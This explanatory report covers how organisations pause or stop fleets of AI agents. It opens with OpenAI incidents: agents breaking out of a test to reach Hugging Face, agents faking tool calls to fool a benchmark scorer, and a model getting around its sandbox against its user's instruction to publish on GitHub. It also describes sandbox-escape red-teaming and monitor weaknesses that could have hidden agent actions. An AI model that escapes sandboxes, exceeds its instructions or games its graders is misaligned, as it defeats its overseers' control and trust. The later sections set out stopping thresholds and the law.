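| First internal sighting of the message board, May 26 | OpenAI begins stopping runs, July 19 | 54 days |
| Network-scanning alert, June 27 | OpenAI begins stopping runs, July 19 | 22 days |
| First confirmed leak from Hugging Face, July 11 | Hugging Face shuts the agents out, July 13 | About 2 days |
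| First confirmed leak from Hugging Face, July 11 | OpenAI begins stopping runs, July 19 | 8.5 days |
| Alert at 12:03, July 19 | OpenAI begins stopping runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI begins stopping runs, July 19 | OpenAI shuts down the additional version, July 29 | 10 days |

Most of the delay came before anyone decided to stop the runs, so a faster kill command would have made little difference in June, though it might have helped on July 19. OpenAI is now developing a company-wide tool that can halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task, and another that ends a run if staff don't respond to an alert. It is also specifying who may decide to pause or terminate activity. These plans suggest that its responders had neither dependable tools of this kind nor clear rules about who could decide in July.

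OpenAI already used some of the missing controls elsewhere. It monitored the written reasoning of its internal coding agents, but had focused less on research workloads such as these. Its coding product Codex also has a mode in which a second model reviews risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

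Based on its own reconstruction, OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. An earlier alert helps only if someone acts on it, and no one did in June.

The agents' transcripts aren't fully reliable evidence of what happened. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All of these were small tests by agents trying to fool the benchmark's scorer, and the researchers can't rule out better-hidden fakes. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave the researchers, unless its monitors use a separate record.

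### Withdrawing a model from staff

OpenAI had withdrawn a model from its own staff earlier in the year. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model, which can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it took actions that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't predicted. In one case, its user had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but it spent an hour getting around its sandbox and then also published them on GitHub, a public code site.

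OpenAI closed the GitHub entry quickly, but other people had already read it and could still use the idea. Six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cite the model's work, including one by a model from Anthropic.

OpenAI paused internal access and made several changes before partly restoring it. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, and gave users a better view of the model's actions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session instead of single actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

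To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be minor. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it could run, so the minor rating may partly reflect luck. OpenAI doesn't say how long the pause lasted or how many actions the monitor missed.

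### Pausing training

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended its pauses from single evaluations to much of its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume.

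For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, but smaller runs continued so that OpenAI could test its safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports a pause of "some aspects of AI training".

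Under a rule added in August, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. The June run continued because staff saw no need to stop it, but the new rule would require them to justify letting it continue. If OpenAI meets both targets, a pause should come within about an hour of detection, compared with five and a half hours on July 19. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

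In September, OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most advanced models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, this was the second pause in three months and followed news that agents had overstepped their tasks on US government websites. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on October 1, after 11 days.

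Before that restart, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents left sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated across boundaries that should have separated them. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It says the tests found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or routes that monitors would detect but not block.

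The pauses and their restarts compare as follows:

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What it did before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Internal access to the long-horizon model | Not stated | Retrained the model, added a monitor that can pause sessions, and replayed earlier failures. It restored only limited access. |
| Some evaluations, early July | About two days for cybersecurity tests | Rebuilt the repository and blocked the route the agents had used. |
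| Research work in which advanced models could run code or use internet tools, from July | Varied. Many workloads of Astra, a forthcoming model, were still paused on August 18. | Required stronger isolation and cleared each workload separately. |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Strengthened and attacked its own research environments, and extended its monitoring. |
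| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | Wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs first. |
| Training and internal use of the most advanced models, September | 11 days | Had agents look for escape routes, fixed what they found and barred internet access. |

The restart on July 7 had the narrowest condition, that a known flaw be fixed, and agents got out again within hours. The September tests were more useful because they checked whether capable agents could still find a way out. But OpenAI set all of these conditions itself and decided when it had met them.

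Outside checks have been limited. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that a trial review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

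## Who should be able to stop a fleet, and when is stopping the wrong choice?

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether an alert justified stopping a test run, and they let it continue. Ordinary computing offers little guidance on such decisions. Foster writes that terminating an operating-system process is "simply an event, never a decision to be weighed". A fleet operator has to weigh it because stopping a healthy run and letting a faulty one continue both cost money.

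### The stopping threshold

Let *p* be the probability that something is wrong, *C* the cost of a needless stop, and *L* the loss from a fault that nobody stops. On average,

cost of stopping = (1 − *p*)*C*

cost of continuing = *pL*

so stopping is cheaper when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose a monitor flags the payment list in the invoice run. A needless stop would cost the company $500 in staff time and late fees, and letting a real fault continue would cost $9,500. The threshold is 500 / (500 + 9,500), or 5%. An operator who stops whenever the probability is 6% will find nothing wrong 94 times in 100, but will still lose less over time than one who lets those runs continue. The estimate of *p* can be rough, because any value between 10% and 60% leads to the same decision.

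The formula assumes that the stop takes effect immediately and prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a share *f* of the loss, the threshold rises to

*C* / (*C* + *fL*)

Delay is one reason for a low *f*. Suppose C1's next 19 payments have wrong account numbers. C1 submits one every 20 seconds, and the company loses $500 on each after the bank recovers what it can.

| Stop takes effect after | Bad payments prevented | Loss prevented | Threshold |
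|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19 | $9,500 | 5% |
| 2 minutes | 13 | $6,500 | 7% |
| 5 minutes | 4 | $2,000 | 20% |
| 6 minutes | 1 | $500 | 50% |

A stop that takes effect slowly prevents less harm, so it needs stronger evidence to justify it. But gathering evidence also takes time, and three more bad payments go out every minute.

Partial stops also lower *f*. Stopping C1's parent but leaving C1 running would prevent almost none of the loss, so hardly any evidence could justify it. But weak evidence can justify a well-chosen partial stop. Suppose that blocking only payments to recently changed accounts would cost $100 if needless and prevent 80% of the loss. The block is then worth using at a probability of 1.3% or more, and stopping the whole run becomes the better choice only above 17%.

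The cost *C* depends mostly on whether the work can resume after a stop. If the run continues from its saved state, a needless stop might cost $50, and the threshold drops to 0.5%. If the agents have to start over, a needless stop might cost $5,000, and the threshold rises to 34%.

Some stops do harm of their own. Killing C1 between a payment and the record of it could lead the company to pay the invoice twice. If every stop causes an average extra loss *D*, the threshold becomes

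(*C* + *D*) / (*C* + *L*)

With *D* at $1,000, that is 15%. When *D* is at least as large as *L*, stopping never saves money, even if the fault is certain. This might be true of an agent that is recalling a wrong payment. On a larger scale, IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* warns that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it.

Pausing the run to check is often the best choice. If a two-minute pause and a call to the supplier together cost $30 and settle the matter, pausing is better than continuing when *p* is above 0.3%, and better than cancelling when *p* is below 94%. This advantage depends on the pause actually holding back payments, which Khan's tests showed is not guaranteed.

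### False alarms

To estimate *p* from a monitor's accuracy, the operator also needs to know how rare faults are. Suppose one run in 1,000 has a faulty payment list, and the monitor catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of healthy runs. In 10,000 runs it will raise about 9.5 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so an alarm is right 8.7% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold. Stopping at every alarm would waste about $50,000 but prevent losses of about $90,000.

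If the monitor flagged 2% of healthy runs instead, only 4.5% of alarms would indicate a real fault. The needless stops would then cost about $100,000, more than the faults themselves would cost. A small change in the false-alarm rate can therefore make a worthwhile automatic stop wasteful, so an operator needs to measure that rate on real runs before turning on automatic stopping.

Even the worthwhile version would annoy people, since about ten of every eleven stops would interrupt good work. According to ETN, Check Point thinks such stops could leave a software migration, a customer's request or a report unfinished. Check Point treats the kill switch as a last resort, both for this reason and because users may work around it. If staff moved half of the runs to a tool without the monitor, the company would lose about half of its $40,000 net benefit. It would lose more if they moved the largest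 payment runs, which have the tightest deadlines. Check Point's warning about workarounds is plausible, but it isn't based on a measured bypass rate.

### Automatic triggers and human decisions

Check Point's reason for stopping hijacked agents automatically is that a person can't react fast enough. Reid and colleagues examine a more general form of this problem, in which the people overseeing agents are overwhelmed before they can intervene. A person who has to judge hundreds of alerts will either get to the urgent ones too late or approve them without looking.

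On the other hand, a person may have information the monitor lacks, for example that the supplier called yesterday about its new account. The threshold for stopping also changes with the situation, and a fixed trigger doesn't adjust for this. A needless stop costs more on the last day of the month, when late payments incur penalties.

Splitting the decision between software and a person keeps much of the benefit of each. Software can pause a run on weak evidence, because a pause is easy to reverse, and leave a person to decide whether to cancel it. The default when nobody answers matters as much as who decides. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for example, the default is to pause. An opinion article in Gulf News calls such a rule useful but notes that it depends on detection and execution. Thirty minutes would also be far too long for C1, which could submit 90 payments in that time. For payments,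 the pause should come first, followed by the half hour for questions.

### Is detection the harder problem?

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, compares his company's kill switch to a car's airbag, a safeguard worth having even in a system designed to work correctly. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga told Cybernews that a brake "doesn't tell you when to press it". He thinks the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop, and proving afterwards what it did.

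The threshold supports Parnes on the choice of agent. Suppose the operator is right about which agent is at fault with probability *q*, and that stopping the wrong one wastes *C* and leaves the whole loss in place. Stopping the chosen agent then pays only when

*pq* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If all seven agents in the invoice run look equally suspicious, *q* is one in seven. At the same costs as before, the operator would need to be 35% sure of a fault before stopping one at random. Pausing all seven or blocking their payments would usually be better.

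The reply to Parnes is that a control has to exist before anyone can use it well. OpenAI's experience supports both sides, since a faster switch would have made little difference in June but might have helped on July 19.

When a stop is cheap and reversible, the monitor that triggers it can raise more false alarms and still be worth using. In the example above, a monitor that catches 95% of faults is worth connecting to a $500 stop only if it flags fewer than about 1.8% of healthy runs. If a stop costs $50, the monitor can flag up to 18%. A company with a mediocre monitor may therefore gain more from making its runs resumable than from buying a better monitor.

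### The owning team or a central authority

The team that owns a run usually knows best what an interruption would cost. It also bears that cost, while other departments may bear the loss from a fault. If the accounts team bears all of the $500 interruption cost but only $1,000 of the $9,500 loss, its own threshold for stopping is 33%, and it will let runs continue that the company would want to stop.

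A central security team has the opposite bias, because it may take the blame for the whole loss and hardly notice the late invoices. If a needless stop costs it only $50, its threshold is 0.5%. Each team can make a decision that is sensible for itself but wrong for the company.

The security team can also see patterns across many runs, and it may have to act at night, when nobody in accounts is awake. But Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal switch is nearly impossible to implement and that companies should concentrate on the agents they control. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert recommends that a company inventory all its agents and divide them into smaller local groups, whose access it can limit or revoke through its existing cloud services. A central team can then stop the payment agents without stopping the whole fleet.

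It is reasonable to let many people pause a run, fewer cancel it, and fewer still restart it after an incident, because a mistaken pause does little harm but a premature restart can bring back the fault. Gulf News recommends agreeing in advance who may stop activity and who may approve a restart, with technical staff explaining how to disconnect a system and business staff explaining what the interruption would affect. For the invoice run, a restart could require approval from both the head of accounts payable and someone from security.

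The software vendor may also be able to stop the fleet. IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should have the final say when an agent is part of a business product. The vendor may be first to notice a fault that affects many customers, but it won't know that one of them is in the middle of a payment run. A contract could require the vendor to warn customers before a stop when time allows, and to let them resume only after they have run their own checks. Organisations whose agents share an environment also need to agree on who may stop the agents before connecting them.

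### What law and official guidance require

Most of the binding rules and proposals cover high-risk uses or the developers of the largest models. A company that uses an agent for ordinary work, such as processing invoices, will mainly find voluntary guidance.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use. Where appropriate, this includes a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". Killing an agent halfway through an operation might not meet that standard. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring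 and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products under other EU safety laws. An agent that only pays suppliers is probably not high-risk.

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text its sponsor Ted Lieu prepared for filing. It would cover commercial providers that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a model whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. The Department of Homeland Security would require them to be able to:

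- stop the model from running,
- end users' access to it,
- suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and
- shut the model down.

When writing the rules, the department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

The department could order a stop after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These include interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and its logs, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this by audit or inspection. A company could ask for reconsideration within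 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

This wording leaves two gaps. First, the emergency power begins only once an incident has occurred, so evidence of a risk would not be enough. An order could still come before a loss, because some incidents, such as concealment from a monitor, need not involve any damage. Second, the definition excludes events in structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and most of them ran on an internal model, so it is unclear whether the law would have applied. Customers face a different problem, because an order to stop a model would stop every run that depends on it, including an invoice run that is working properly and is halfway through its payments.

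In September, Senator John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in advanced models and leave the companies in charge of using it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator Rand Paul objected that a broad mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could mean more delay. The day before, Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) had reported that none of three AI bills before Congress had a timetable for a vote.

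On September 18, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order that gave officials and outside experts until November 16 to recommend changes to the law. The order itself does not require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

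The resulting report proposes letting the state halt a model when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Unlike the House text, the proposal would not require an incident to have occurred first. The order would take effect immediately, though a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that large developers would have to show that they can shut down their models, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within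 30 Days* describes the power as a backstop for when the developer can't or won't contain the danger.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on August 20 for any organisation that builds or runs agents. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the advice recommends an emergency shutdown capability so that an organisation can quickly "pull the plug". Gulf News adds that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, so emergency controls may also have to restrict its network access and cut its link to the systems that run its model. DIGIT reports that, for higher-risk uses, the NCSC wants named people or groups to be responsible for what agents do and wants the agents monitored in real time. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that the advice is interim and that formal guidance will replace it.

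In May, the NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It advises organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes altogether. Doing so avoids having to stop agents later.

Two other voluntary frameworks make similar recommendations. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2023, asks organisations to set up ways to override or deactivate systems that stray from their intended use, and to assign responsibility for doing so. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, recommends limits on what agents can reach, human approval at significant steps, and a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. It also warns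 that people can come to trust an automated system too readily, which would weaken those approvals.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Latest status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk systems | Adopted. The duties apply from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028. |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Providers of the largest commercial models | The U.S. House of Representatives recorded its introduction as H.R. 9917 on July 23. Not law. |
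| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers of advanced models | The Senate blocked a fast-track request on September 16. Not law. |
| California's executive order and report | State officials now; large developers if legislators act | By November 26 the governor's staff had drafted a bill, which he wanted passed within 30 days. The state does not yet have the shutdown power. |
| NCSC advice of August 2026 | Any organisation that builds or runs agents | Voluntary and interim. |
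| Joint guidance of May 2026 | Any organisation that adopts agents | Voluntary. |
| NIST and Singapore frameworks | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Voluntary. |

### Who should hold each control

None of these measures specifies who within a company should hold each control. The following allocation is a suggestion based on how each control fails and how much harm a mistake would do.

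| Control | Main operational risk | Who should hold it | What to check before using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Parallel tool calls still take effect. | Anyone on duty, and automatic monitors. | Does a gate hold back payments and emails during the pause? |
| Resume | The run repeats an effect or acts on an outdated approval. | The run's owner, together with security after an incident. | Which effects have already gone through? Are approvals, logins and prices still valid? |
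| Cancel | A late tool call lands after the run shows as cancelled. | The run's owner. | Which calls are in progress, and what will the clean-up do? |
| Kill | An operation ends half finished, or a supervisor program restarts the agent. | On-call engineers and security. | Is an irreversible step under way? Could anything revive the agent? |
| Operator message | The model ignores it, or the harness never delivers it. | The team that runs the agents. | Does it make sense on its own, and can every affected agent receive it? |
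| Replan | An agent continues under the old plan. | The run's owner. | Which agents hold outdated facts, and will the gateway refuse their old requests? |
| Budget cap | The run stops before it has recorded its work, or parallel calls exceed the limit. | The manager who pays for the run sets it, and software enforces it. | Do all sub-agents draw on one ledger? Is there a reserve for an orderly ending? |
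| Attestation | A harmless edit blocks a healthy agent, or an approved agent acts on false data. | Security. | Is the list of approved versions current? What happens if the verifier fails? |
| Cascade stop | It misses agents outside the tree, or ends one that is repairing damage. | The run's owner, and security in an emergency. | Has the control plane blocked new agents? Which descendants should keep running? |
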